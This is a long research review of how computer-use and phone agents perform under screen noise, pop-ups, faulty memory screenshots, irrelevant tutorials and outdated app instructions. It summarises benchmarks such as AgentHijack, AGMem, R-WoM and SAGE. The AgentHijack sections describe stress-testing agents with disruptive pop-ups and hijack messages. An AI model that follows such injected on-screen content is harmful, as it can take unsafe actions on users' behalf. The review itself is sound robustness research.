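Browser-Use lost four times as much performance as Self-Operating Computer, which sees only the screenshot, even though Browser-Use also receives the page's structure (the browser's own list of buttons, links and text). Both ran on GPT-5.5, so the model doesn't explain the gap. One likely reason is that *RealGUINoise* adds web noise by editing the page's code, so a new banner appears in the structure as well as in the screenshot. The two agents differ in other ways too, and *RealGUINoise* treats the pattern as exploratory. The Claude agent's low figure is harder to interpret because it was the only agent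 that ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

AppAgent's figure is based on very few tasks. Without disturbances, AppAgent and Mobile-Agent-E each completed 14 of the 35 phone tasks, and the published percentages fit only if eight of those 14 were in the visual category. In that case, AppAgent still completed three of the eight when disturbed, and Mobile-Agent-E completed seven.

The benchmark also measures safety, the share of attempts with no unsafe action or consequence, such as landing on a page that displays a hijack message. Across all types of noise, Claude Computer Use's safety score fell from 98.6% to 78.6%, the largest drop among the desktop and web agents, and AppAgent's fell from 100% to 54.3%. An agent can therefore keep most of its task success under visual noise and still become much less safe under other types of noise.

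A fourth measure, the action difference rate, is the number of steps that must be substituted, deleted or inserted to turn the undisturbed trajectory into the noisy one, divided by the length of the undisturbed trajectory. Even when the agent completed the task both times, the rate averaged 0.81, or about eight edits for every ten steps. Some of that difference is surely ordinary variation, since an agent rarely takes the same sequence of steps twice. Comparing two undisturbed attempts would show how much.

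### Display settings on phones

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, disturbed the 116 phone tasks of AndroidWorld in three ways. State perturbations are mostly display changes, such as larger text, a dark theme or a rotated screen, so they resemble AgentHijack's visual disturbances more than its locked screen. Transition perturbations interrupt the task with events such as a notification or an advertisement. Action perturbations delay, drop or block the agent's actions. Each task had one perturbation, the same for all eight open models.

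The six models from the GUI-Owl family lost between 13.4 and 24.6 points overall. Liu and colleagues find that display changes caused the largest and most uniform losses, whereas one GUI-Owl model lost 2.3 points to interruptions and another lost 29.5. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B is an exception, losing 13.6 points to display changes but 19.6 to action perturbations and 26.1 to interruptions. Losses to display changes also differed widely between two UI-TARS models, at 3.5 and 34.7 points, though these are measured against scores that the models' developers published for the whole benchmark. Each model attempted each disturbed task only once.

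Display changes lower success because agents keep clicking where a button used to be. When nothing happens, they often repeat the same click, sometimes dozens of times, without looking for the button again. A slightly more compact display, with the density at 85% and the size at 94% of normal, cut the GUI-Owl models' average success from 59.4% to 12.5% on the small group of tasks with this change. The misplaced clicks fit the evidence from still screenshots that agents learn where buttons usually are and click there even when the button is hidden.

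### Adding a check on the screen

Sun and colleagues also built AgentHijack-Agent, an agent meant to withstand disturbances. In it, a retrained UI-TARS-1.5-7B takes the actions while an "onlooker" watches. By default, the onlooker is the same retrained model with different prompts.

The retraining aims to improve grounding. The model attempts the same task four times, each with randomly chosen visual disturbances. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with a penalty of 1 for a badly formatted response. The training method, a form of reinforcement learning, then compares each attempt's reward r_i with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

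A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

Training makes actions from attempts with a positive A_i more likely and actions from attempts with a negative A_i less likely. If all four attempts fail, there is no success to learn from, so the researchers replace one with a successful attempt from earlier in training, if they have one.

Before a task begins, the onlooker checks the opening screenshot against a list of known problems. If it finds one, it reports the problem and requests a repaired environment. During the task, it compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a short description of what changed. The acting model receives these descriptions along with the earlier screenshots, which should help it notice changes it did not cause.

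AgentHijack-Agent completed 27.8% of undisturbed tasks, 3.6 points more than the original model. Its lead grew to 11.2 points with pop-ups and 9.7 with the locked screen, but averaged only 2.4 points across the other seven disturbances. Its score also fell further from its undisturbed level than the original model's did with low resolution (15.3 points compared with 12.5) and with a missing network (4.7 compared with 2.2). Apart from pop-ups and the locked screen, its gains therefore mostly reflect better general performance rather than greater robustness to disturbances.

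The gain on the locked screen is weak evidence of improvement on unfamiliar problems, because the onlooker's list contains only a login screen and a missing connection, the same two faults that the benchmark introduces before a task. Sun and colleagues also drew their 128 training tasks from the benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from familiarity with it.

Removing the retraining, the descriptions or the opening check lowered success in the ablations. Stronger disturbances also lowered success, but AgentHijack-Agent outperformed the original model at each strength, and also when the researchers changed the wording of the pop-ups or the timing of the stray clicks. Larger models did better as onlookers. The onlooker is prompted for the main visual difference "caused by the action", which may limit its performance. After a stray click, that wording encourages the mistake that the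 descriptions should prevent, and the gain on stray clicks was only 1.8 points.

Liu and colleagues tried a similar check without retraining the model. Before each action, the model checks whether it is repeating a failed action, whether its last action worked, whether something is in the way and whether it is still on the task. If it finds a problem, it briefly tries to fix it. With GUI-Owl-7B, failures fell from 60 to 50 of the 116 disturbed tasks and from 44 to 35 of the undisturbed ones. The check helped in both conditions but hardly changed the gap between them.

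### Comparing these losses with those from faulty context

Both AgentHijack and OS-SPEAR tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B. The model lost 58% of its task success with pop-ups in AgentHijack, and 28% of its step success with an unrelated list of steps in OS-SPEAR. These losses are not directly comparable because one is measured over whole tasks and the other over single steps. If steps were independent, a 28% loss on each of five steps would leave 0.72⁵, or 19%, of the original task success, a loss of 81%. Errors cluster in real tasks, so the true loss would probably be smaller, but measuring it would require testing the same list in running tasks.

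The tests also used different tasks and different amounts of disturbance. A pop-up covering a quarter of a desktop has no obvious equivalent in a list of phone instructions. The choice of agent matters just as much, since visual noise hurt one agent four times as much as another running the same model. If one agent is tested with text and another with images, the difference between their results could come entirely from the agents.

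None of these tests combined faulty memory with a disturbed screen in the same run. Agents in RealGUINoise began without persistent memory, and those in AgentHijack had only the history of the current attempt. The results show that a disturbed screen alone may reduce an agent's task success by anything from a few percent to more than half, but not whether an agent relies more on faulty memory when the screen is disturbed.

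A disturbed screen can also give an agent incorrect context. In AndroidReality, some agents did not notice that a click had failed and based later decisions on the assumption that it had worked. Others closed a pop-up correctly but then resumed at the wrong point or declared the task complete. Images can also corrupt memories that an agent stores for later tasks.

### A matched comparison

A direct comparison would run one agent on the same live tasks under four conditions: undisturbed, with faulty context, with a disturbed screen, and with both. If the task success rates are p₀, p_c, p_s and p_cs, the relative losses from context and screen are

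L_c = (p₀ − p_c) / p₀ and L_s = (p₀ − p_s) / p₀

If each disturbance removes the same proportion of successes whether or not the other is present, p_cs should equal p_c × p_s / p₀. For example, an agent that completes 80% of tasks undisturbed and 60% with either disturbance alone should complete 45% with both. A result of 30% would suggest that the agent relies more on faulty context when the screen is hard to read, or that faulty context makes it worse at handling screen disturbances.

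Two more conditions would make the results easier to interpret. Neutral text of the same length would show how much harm comes from a longer prompt alone, and correct context would show whether the agent uses such material at all.

The disturbances should also begin at the same point, which a method from Bang and colleagues would make possible. They record an agent's successful run, repeat its actions several times, and keep the run only if it succeeds every time. They can then replay it to a chosen step and introduce an error from a known state. Researchers could introduce either the faulty note or the screen disturbance at that step and let the agent continue freely. They would also have to make both last equally long, because a note in the prompt normally stays for the whole task, while a pop-up disappears once the agent closes it.

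The hardest part of comparing wrong memories with screen disturbances is making them equally strong. For misleading messages, researchers could show the agent the same sentence, such as advice to look for the read-receipts switch under Chats, as a retrieved memory in one run and as a banner in the app in another. Any difference would then come from where the agent read it. Masking and noise have no equivalent in text, so researchers would have to test several strengths and match them by their effect on people.

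The experiment would need many runs. Suppose the true success rates with faulty context and with a disturbed screen differ by 5 points, and a fifth of the paired runs have different outcomes. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes roughly

n = 7.84 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 630

pairs of runs, or nearly two passes through OSWorld's 369 tasks in each condition. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the real number would be somewhat higher.

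## Screenshots from past tasks as misleading memory (AGMem)

A screenshot saved from a successful task is accurate, but most of what it shows is irrelevant to the next step of a new task. The useful part may be one icon on a crowded desktop. In June 2026, the paper on Action-Grounded Visual Memory (AGMem), a memory system for computer-use agents, tested what happens when an agent receives such screenshots along with the current one. AGMem stores only the region that an action changed, to try to keep the benefit of past screenshots without the harm.

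The agent in the AGMem study ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and attempted desktop tasks from OSWorld. At each step it received the instruction, the current screenshot and up to three recent steps from the same attempt. When memory was used, it also received steps retrieved from AgentNet, a dataset of computer tasks recorded from people rather than from the agent's own attempts. It completed 20.4% of tasks with full screenshots as memory, compared with 18.3% without memory. The ways it failed changed more than this small gain suggests.

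### Four types of failure

A language model examined the record of each unsuccessful task, including the agent's reasoning, and assigned every failure label that applied. A cognitive failure is a wrong decision about the task, such as writing a formula with its thresholds reversed or declaring completion too early. Visual state misunderstanding means the agent misreads the screen, for example by treating an image as selected when a text box is selected. Hidden operation blindness means the agent can't find an operation that is out of sight, such as a command inside a menu or a keyboard shortcut. In a grounding error, the agent identifies the right target in its reasoning but misses it when clicking or dragging.

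| Failure type | No memory | Full screenshots | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | −7.6 |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | −3.5 |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | +11.7 |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | +8.6 |

The labeling prompt defines these percentages as shares of all tasks. But no whole number out of OSWorld's 369 tasks rounds to 82.6%, so the percentages are shares of either a smaller set of tasks or only the failed ones. Each of the four rates moves in the same direction either way. The fall in visual misunderstanding is small enough to be due to chance.

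The labels are also too broad to explain much about any particular failure. If the percentages are shares of all tasks, 79.6% of tasks with full screenshots failed and 78.8% were labeled with hidden operation blindness, so the label fits nearly every failure.

### How an old screenshot misdirects a click

According to the developers, full screenshots help an agent recognize a state but encourage it to treat the old example as a template when it has to act. In one of their cases, the agent must apply the Dissolve transition to the first slide in LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program. The transition settings are behind a small icon in the right sidebar, but without memory, the agent guessed that they were in the Slide menu. A full screenshot from a related task could help the agent find the right route, but the icon was a tiny part of the image, among many unrelated controls.

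Suppose the old screenshot showed Impress filling a screen 1,920 pixels wide, with the sidebar icon 1,895 pixels from the left. In the new task, the window covers only the left two thirds of the screen, and the icon is at 1,255. An agent that correctly learns from the screenshot to use the icon, but copies its old position, makes a grounding error: it clicks 640 pixels too far right and may hit another program. This example is invented, but phone agents in AndroidReality made the same kind of mistake when they kept clicking where a button had been before the display changed.

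An agent can also copy the wrong task. The labeling prompt's fifth category, memory over-following, covers this. Its example is an agent that is working in LibreOffice but keeps opening Visual Studio Code because a retrieved memory was about that program's auto-save setting. Agents had similar trouble with step lists for another task, but here the misleading steps come with screenshots.

Telling the agent which screenshot is current may not be enough to prevent these mistakes. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about one image while other images were present. The extra images lowered accuracy even when the model correctly identified the relevant one. In Qwen2.5-VL, part of the interference passed through middle-layer connections between the distracting images and the text of the question. Training the model to give consistent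 answers with and without distracting images raised its accuracy with five distractors by an average of 16 percentage points. The questions tested perception, not software use, but an agent with five old screenshots in its prompt faces a similar problem.

Some of the rise in grounding errors might come from how errors are labeled. A miss counts as a grounding error only if the agent chose the right target, so an agent that chooses the right target more often has more chances to make one. This can't explain the rise in hidden operation blindness, because that label has no such condition.

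### Cropping, retrieval and recovery

AGMem decides which part of a screenshot to keep by comparing the screens before and after an action. It subtracts one from the other pixel by pixel, filters out gradual background changes and isolated specks, and draws the tightest box around what remains. It then expands the box to the smallest panel, dialog or window that contains it. If it finds no suitable container, it keeps the box, and if nothing changed, it keeps the whole screenshot. It would therefore crop little when an action replaces the entire screen.

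The crop comes from the later screenshot, so it shows the result of the action, such as an opened settings panel. Each memory is a triple

m_t = (s_i, a_t, C_t)

of a subtask label s_i, the action a_t and the crop C_t. In the Impress task, a crop of the sidebar led the agent to click the transition icon. A crop doesn't show where on the desktop it came from, so the agent has to find the matching control on its current screen. However, the recorded action may still contain the old coordinates.

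AGMem searches this store in two stages. Before starting a task, it divides the user's instruction into subtasks and selects a small group of past recordings that together cover them. At each step, it searches only within that group. The query gives equal weight to the agent's description of its current subtask and the crop from the previous step, since the next action hasn't produced a crop yet. AGMem then adds the five closest memories to the prompt. Selecting the recordings first should keep out similar-looking steps from unrelated tasks.

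Before each action, a language model also checks the recent screenshots and the proposed action for signs of an error. If it finds one, AGMem blocks the action and searches a separate recovery store. Each entry in that store comes from a recording in which somebody made a mistake and later corrected it, and pairs the faulty steps with the correction.

In one task, the agent had to stream a video in the VLC media player. It opened the right dialog, missed the Play button and assumed it had finished. Cropped memories of successful steps didn't help, because they gave it no reason to doubt that assumption. With the recovery store, the agent pressed Ctrl+N, which reopened the dialog, and completed the task.

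### Success rates

The developers report a 33.3% improvement over full screenshots. In absolute terms, success rose from 20.4% to 27.2%, or about 25 more tasks if the test covered all 369. They also tested crops without the narrower search or the recovery store:

| Measure | Full screenshots | Crops only | Complete AGMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Task success* | 20.4% | 25.8% | 27.2% |
| Cognitive failure | 75.0% | 72.4% | 67.1% |
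| Visual state misunderstanding | 69.6% | 68.3% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 78.8% | 60.3% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 36.1% | 32.1% | 22.5% |

Cropping accounts for 5.4 of the 6.8 points gained. If a fifth of 369 tasks had different outcomes under two setups, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 points. On that assumption, the gain from cropping is probably real, but the other 1.4 points, from the rest of AGMem, could easily be chance. So could the 2.1 points that full screenshots added to an agent without memory.

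The rate of visual misunderstanding fell from 73.1% without memory to 32.3% with AGMem, which the developers credit to compact crops. But with crops alone the rate was still 68.3%, so nearly all of the fall came only when the narrower search and the recovery check were added. Success rose by only 1.4 points despite this large fall. Many failed tasks had several labels, so fixing one problem may often have left another that was enough to make the task fail. Grounding errors were also more common with crops alone than without any memory, which suggests that even a relevant crop can lead the agent to click in the wrong place.

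AGMem's advantage over full screenshots was much smaller on other benchmarks. On AgentNetBench, which scores single steps, accuracy was 25.8% without memory, 28.1% with full screenshots and 28.8% with AGMem. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, all three agents completed 2.0% of the tasks.

All these agents performed far below what GPT-5.4 mini can do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* reports that it scored 72.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, at the highest reasoning setting. The benchmark's revision is unlikely to explain most of the gap of more than 40 points, so the reasoning setting and the software around the model probably matter a great deal. A better-configured agent might find the sidebar icon without any memory, in which case an old screenshot could only distract it.

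### Relevance, length or recovery

Cropping both removes irrelevant content and shortens the input, so we can't tell from AGMem's results which of the two helped. *MementoGUI* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating these effects. It gave two agents a running memory of the current task, made of short summaries and cropped images, and then added material from past tasks. The scores are the percentages of actions that matched the recorded ones on GUI-Odyssey, a set of phone tasks that span several apps.

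| Past episode added | UI-Venus-1.5-8B | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.69 | 48.25 |
| Random | 64.46 | 45.66 |
| Most similar | 64.40 | 48.08 |
| Chosen by a trained selector | 68.32 | 49.45 |

A random episode lowered the agents' scores by about 3 points, but well-chosen past experience helped slightly. More input is therefore not harmful in itself, though the selector may also have passed on less material. For UI-Venus, the most similar episode was no better than a random one. A plain similarity search can evidently return accurate memories that do as much harm as unrelated ones, so AGMem's narrower search is sensible even though its measured benefit is small.

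The cropped images also helped. When Zeng and colleagues removed them and kept the summaries, the two agents' scores fell by 3.5 and 0.7 points. The researchers write that their memory consistently improves on agents with no history, but on a set of web tasks, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B got 17.8% of steps right without history and 16.4% with the complete memory.

Storing smaller images can improve results only slightly. *MAGNET* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stored images of individual buttons and icons with descriptions of what they do. In phone tests with two models, these raised grounding accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.9 points. The researchers think such images mainly help with icons a model hasn't seen before, which are rare in existing benchmarks.

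The explanation that accompanies the pictures in memory may matter more than their size. *SkillLens* (2026) compared four memory setups on 64 web actions. The agent got 3 right with no memory, 4 with text alone, and 5 with a past screenshot and a crop of its target. It got 12 right when the same two images came with a description of the procedure and of when it applies. This input was presumably no shorter, so a reduction in length can't explain the gain. The sample is tiny, though, and the difference between 12 and 5 is statistically significant at the 5% level only if the 12 correct actions include at least four of the earlier 5.

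Some evidence suggests that length also matters. In *Auto-scaling Continuous Memory for GUI Agent* (2025), agents did worse when given more than about ten text memories, but kept improving with more memories when each was compressed into as few as eight vectors. Without compression, a past task could take up more than 15,000 tokens, the units of text and image that a model processes. On OSWorld, agents given memories from websites succeeded 24.7% of the time with text memories and 26.7% with compressed ones, compared with 26.4% without memory. These differences are small, but on phone tasks with detailed step instructions, text memories lowered accuracy from 45.6% to 37.4%, while compressed memories lowered it only to 44.9%. The researchers say text memories do worse because they encourage agents to copy explicit actions into unfamiliar software. Compression may therefore help by removing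 those details as well as by saving space.

Two controls would settle the question for AGMem. One would replace each crop with an equally large crop from an irrelevant part of the same screenshot, which removes the relevant content without changing the length. The other would keep the full screenshot but black out everything outside the useful region. If the masked screenshot worked as well as a crop, the gain would come from removing distractions. If it led to more misplaced clicks, the likely cause would be the button's old position.

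The recovery store's contribution is the least certain part of the design, because AGMem adds it together with the narrower search. Its error check might also help without any stored examples. In the VLC task, the agent's main problem was that it believed it had finished, so blocking that conclusion and asking it to look again might have been enough.

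## Desktop agents given irrelevant tutorials (R-WoM)

Irrelevant knowledge doesn't always do visible harm, although an unrelated list of steps lowered the score of every phone agent that Wu and colleagues tested. In *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) gave desktop and web agents tutorials chosen by an automatic search. When the search failed to find the right tutorial, the agents still completed every task that a comparable agent without tutorials completed.

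### How R-WoM uses a tutorial

R-WoM stands for retrieval-augmented world model. The world model is a language model that predicts how an action will change the screen, so that an agent can compare several actions before taking one. Its predictions can be wrong for a particular program, and R-WoM tries to correct them with tutorials.

Before the task starts, a language model rewrites the user's request as a clearer query. A similarity search compares the query with more than 30,000 passages from WikiHow and official software manuals, and a language model reorders the results by relevance. The agent keeps the top five passages, E. At each step, a policy model proposes one or more actions. For each candidate j, the world model reads the passages and predicts the next few states, τ_j. A ranking R then compares these predicted futures with the goal g, and the agent takes the best candidate:

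a* = argmax_j R(τ_j, g, E)

The same language model does the proposing, predicting and ranking. For the predictions, Mei and colleagues instruct it to refer to a tutorial if its operations match the current situation, and otherwise to rely on the model's own knowledge.

The R-WoM evaluation used 87 tasks from OSWorld and 113 from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, all chosen because relevant tutorials existed for them. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

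| Model and benchmark | Neither | Tutorials only | Predictions only | R-WoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, OSWorld | 26.4% | 30.8% | 28.4% | 37.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OSWorld | 22.4% | 22.2% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OSWorld | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.2% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, WebArena | 21.8% | 22.4% | 24.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, WebArena | 27.7% | 30.7% | 29.8% | 33.2% |
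| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, WebArena | 28.9% | 32.8% | 31.9% | 34.6% |

R-WoM did best in every row, but tutorials explain only part of its lead over the "predictions only" agent. That agent, an earlier method called WebDreamer, also scores each predicted future separately, while R-WoM ranks them together. When Mei and colleagues had R-WoM score futures separately, its OSWorld success rate fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the drop was about as large as R-WoM's whole lead over WebDreamer.

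### When the search failed

The search failed on 4 or 5 OSWorld tasks and 16 or 17 WebArena tasks, depending on the model, for a total of 63 cases across the three models. R-WoM completed the task in 43 of these cases. Both R-WoM and WebDreamer failed in the other 20, so the wrong tutorial never made the agent fail a task it would otherwise have completed.

This is encouraging, but each model had only 14 or 15 successes that an irrelevant tutorial could have undone, and the three models probably succeeded on many of the same tasks. If an irrelevant tutorial made an agent fail one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise complete, the agent would still complete all 14 with probability 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. The results therefore rule out severe harm but not modest harm.

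The tasks also seem to have been easy, since the agents completed 68% of them, compared with 26% to 39% of all tasks. An agent that already knows how to do a task has little reason to consult any tutorial.

The wrong tutorials were not necessarily very misleading. In one failure, the user wanted employees' ages calculated from their birthdays, and the search returned a passage about date and time formats in LibreOffice Calc. The passage is about the right program but doesn't explain the calculation, and an agent that followed it would mainly change how dates look.

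### What may have protected the agents

Mei and colleagues conjecture that two filters made the irrelevant tutorials harmless. One is the reordering step, which can lower the rank of passages that share words with the request but not its purpose. The other is the instruction to use a tutorial only where it matches the situation.

R-WoM does not test how an agent performs with deliberately irrelevant tutorials, or without the instruction to check for a match. Its ablations vary the scoring method, the number of candidate actions, the model and how often the agent makes predictions. It also measures how rewriting and reordering improve the search.

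The prompts give some reason to doubt the conjecture. The reordering prompt includes an instruction to rank the passages but none to reject bad ones, so a bad passage drops out only if five others rank above it. The prompt for ranking the predicted futures includes an instruction to prioritize actions that follow the tutorials, but doesn't repeat the exception for tutorials that don't match.

R-WoM's structure may have done more to protect the agents. The policy proposes actions without seeing the tutorials, so an irrelevant tutorial can't introduce a bad action. At worst, it can make the agent choose the wrong one of its proposed actions, and if the policy proposes only one, the tutorial has no influence. In another version, the policy proposes alternatives only when it is stuck, and the world model runs less than a fifth as often. OSWorld success fell by only about 1.5 points, so the agent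 kept most of the benefit even though tutorials could affect far fewer of its steps.

Developers can also filter more strictly before any text reaches the agent. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) describes a system in which a language model removes unsuitable video tutorials, such as a Windows tutorial when the task is on Ubuntu. The agent then receives a single demonstration before each action.

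### Tutorials without predictions

Mei and colleagues did not test an agent that uses tutorials to rank actions but makes no predictions. In November 2026, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested such an agent in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, using 360 OSWorld tasks, each with its own tutorial. For 110 tasks, annotators found the tutorial online and followed it to confirm that it worked. For the other 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web and wrote the tutorial, which nobody checked.

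In the paper's system, RAG-PolicyJudge (RAG-PJ), a policy proposes three actions and a judge ranks them. Both roles use the same model and receive the tutorial. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs with a 50-step limit. The last two rows add outcomes one step ahead.

| Setup | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and judge, no tutorial | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% |
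| Tutorial for the judge only | 39.5% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| Tutorial for the policy only | 45.7% | 55.4% | 70.9% |
| Tutorial for both (RAG-PJ) | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| RAG-PJ with predicted outcomes | 40.2% | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| RAG-PJ with real outcomes | 43.1% | 57.5% | 70.7% |

Tutorials helped all three models, and the weakest model gained the most. They helped even more on 169 tasks in specialized scientific software, where they raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 30.4% to 48.3%.

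Most of the benefit came from giving the tutorial to the policy. R-WoM doesn't give the policy tutorials, which limits the harm from a bad one but also loses much of the help from a good one. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the original R-WoM, Qwen3-VL-32B completed between 45.8% and 48.0% of tasks, about the same as with a judge that read the tutorial and made no predictions. This suggests that the predictions were not the main source of the gains Mei and colleagues reported, but it doesn't overturn those gains, because the two studies used different tasks, models and prompts.

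To test whether better predictions would help, the researchers replaced the predictions with real outcomes. They ran each candidate action on its own copy of the virtual machine and showed the judge the resulting screenshots. Even when the judge could see three steps ahead, the agent did not do significantly better than RAG-PJ.

One reason is that a good tutorial already describes what should happen next. Without tutorials, giving Qwen3-VL-32B the real outcomes two steps ahead raised its success rate from 47.4% to 50.6%. In its written predictions, the model also often described the next screen wrongly or too vaguely.

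The judge also made poor use of accurate information. Nguyen and colleagues had Gemini classify 2,116 failed attempts in which the judge had seen real outcomes. The most common problem was misjudging whether the task was complete, followed by failing to recognize progress. In one attempt, the agent was looking for an undo setting in a preferences window. The judge chose to scroll again after noting that scrolling had achieved nothing.

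Real outcomes did help with some incomplete tutorials. One task was to travel to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program, within five steps. The tutorial offered three ways to start the journey but didn't mention that two of them only worked if the user first clicked on the main view. RAG-PJ tried one of those two and ran out of steps. The agent with real outcomes tried all three on copies of the machine, saw that only the right-click menu worked, and finished in four steps.

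Like R-WoM, RAG-PJ includes instructions to check the tutorial. The policy should treat the tutorial as a hint and switch methods after two failed attempts, and the judge should trust the screen when it conflicts with the tutorial. But if the tutorial begins with "Infeasible", the agent must give up immediately and ignore everything else. Giving up is the correct answer on an impossible task, so some of the measured benefit may come from tutorials that supply that answer. The agent is also certain to fail a possible task if an unchecked tutorial wrongly begins with "Infeasible".

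The study shows that relevant tutorials help even when some contain mistakes. It did not test tutorials for unrelated tasks or remove the instruction to trust the screen, so it does not show whether RAG-PJ could handle an irrelevant tutorial.

### Correct knowledge that agents can't carry out

Irrelevant knowledge may also look harmless because agents make poor use of knowledge in general. *UI-Evol* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined web guidance retrieved for Agent S2, a successor to Agent S. A person could complete 45 of 50 sampled OSWorld tasks using only that guidance, while the best agent's success rate was 41%. That rate doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 50 or 45, so it may be an average over several runs or come from a different set, but the gap is large either way.

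The researchers give several reasons for it. Guidance often leaves out steps that people find obvious, assumes a different starting point, or recommends actions that are hard for an agent. In one task, the agent had to capitalize every word in a document, and the guidance said to select the text by dragging the mouse, which is correct advice for a person. The agent followed it closely but selected only part of the text, and on its next attempt damaged the document by dragging that part to the end of the passage.

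UI-Evol rewrites such guidance after the agent has tried the task. A model first compares the screenshots before and after each step to work out what happened, which may differ from what the agent intended. It then compares this record with the guidance, looks for the cause of any deviation, and revises the instructions. In the capitalization task, it replaced the dragging step with Ctrl+A.

The revised guidance raised average success on OSWorld from 19.5% to 22.0% with GPT-4o and from 25.6% to 28.4% with OpenAI's o3. Each average covers three runs, and for both models, the worst run with revised guidance beat the best run without it. However, the agent was repeating tasks it had already attempted, so these gains don't show that the revisions would help with new tasks.

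Mei and colleagues found a similar gap between planning and doing. In a separate test of 40 tasks, 85% to 95% of the plans that models wrote with retrieved tutorials agreed with the correct procedure, compared with 50% to 65% without them. But the same models completed at most 39% of tasks with R-WoM. Both good and bad tutorials will have less effect on an agent that often fails for reasons unrelated to its knowledge.

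### Why an unrelated step list did more harm

In OS-SPEAR, the unrelated step list lowered step success by 11 points on average. Two things may have protected R-WoM's agents: the instruction to check for a match, and the fact that the policy never received the tutorial. An experiment could separate their effects by giving irrelevant tutorials directly to the policy, with and without the instruction. If the instruction were enough, developers could add it instead of training an agent to judge which knowledge is reliable.

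Stronger models may be harder to mislead, but model strength is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which showed no harm in R-WoM, belongs to a family whose three larger models each lost 4.2 to 6.1 points when given the unrelated list. An effect of that size could easily go unnoticed in 14 tasks.

The form of the text probably matters too. A tutorial usually names its program and purpose, as in "Print from Chrome", which helps an agent notice when it doesn't apply. A step list contains only commands, without these clues. R-WoM's search also tended to return passages related to the request, whereas the step lists in OS-SPEAR came from other tasks.

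Finally, R-WoM scores whole tasks, while OS-SPEAR scores single steps. In a whole task, an agent can recover from a wrong click, but a tutorial that stays in the prompt can also mislead it repeatedly, and some mistakes, such as saving over a file, are hard to undo.

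## Training agents to judge outdated instructions (SAGE)

An app update can make correct instructions wrong. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (September 2026) measured how often this happens by manually comparing the steps for 176 tasks in older and newer versions of 20 popular phone apps. Only 44% of the tasks kept exactly the same steps. The paper also introduces SAGE (Self-explored, Assessment-Guided Execution), which trains an agent to judge a supplied path (a list of steps given with its task) before acting on it.

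In the other tasks, developers added or removed steps, moved the starting point or rerouted the path, renamed controls, or introduced detours that distract from the goal. If "Read receipts" becomes "Seen status", an agent can probably still recognize the switch. Moving the switch is worse because the old path then leads to the wrong menu. Advertisements, regional differences and tests of alternative designs also change what a user sees without a new version, so a version number alone can't show whether a path is current.

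In *TransBench*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured change by screen instead of by task. They collected Android screenshots from older and newer versions of about 80 widely used Chinese apps and found significant differences in 74.6% of them. In 20 pairs they examined closely, 29.6% of the buttons and other elements had stayed the same, 30.8% were new and 14.0% had disappeared. Yet models found described buttons about equally well in both versions. Qwen2.5-VL, the most accurate, found 88.9% of its targets in the old versions and 90.3% in the new ones. The target was always on the screen in these tests, so the models never had to work out where a function had moved. Updates therefore probably do more harm by changing the route to a function than by changing how buttons look.

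General plans may still work after exact steps stop working. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six versions each, modeled on different eras of web design. Recorded steps could not be reused across versions, so people refined a general plan for each task on one version, and an agent then followed it on all six. The agent succeeded on 757 of 768 training tasks, but it also received each task's desired outcome, so this rate overstates how well a plan works by itself.

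### The cost of following an old path

SAGE gave three fine-tuned models paths that were correct in the older app versions, and the models did noticeably worse on the newer versions. This doesn't show that an outdated path is worse than none, because success would also fall if the path had merely stopped helping.

*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) compared outdated experience with no stored experience on 45 phone tasks in nine apps, using two real versions of each app. Its agent, which ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 47.7% of tasks on the new versions with no stored experience and 37.6% with paths recorded on the old versions, a drop of 10.1 points. Paths recorded on the new versions raised success by 45.6 points. The old paths lowered success in all nine apps. If they had no effect, nine results in the same direction would occur by chance only about once in 256 experiments.

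The average loss ranged from 8.4 points when an update rearranged the screen to 12.7 when it added a dialog or permission request. Many failures were hard to notice because, in 62.2% of cases, a step the update had broken still matched something on the screen. The agent acted on it and discovered the problem three steps later. For example, an Account button may still be there after an update moves the read-receipts switch elsewhere.

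Two features of the experiment probably make the loss larger than it would be for many agents. The software replayed the stored steps directly, without having the model check whether they still applied. The researchers also chose releases that had changed a screen along a recorded path, so the result doesn't describe an average update.

### How SAGE builds and damages paths

SAGE first collects correct paths by exploring apps on real phones. A multimodal model divides each screen into navigation, functions, repetitive content and distractions. The explorer concentrates on navigation and functions, tries a few repetitive items and skips advertisements. It merges two screens if their controls largely overlap and the model judges them equivalent, since otherwise every refresh of a news feed would add a new screen.

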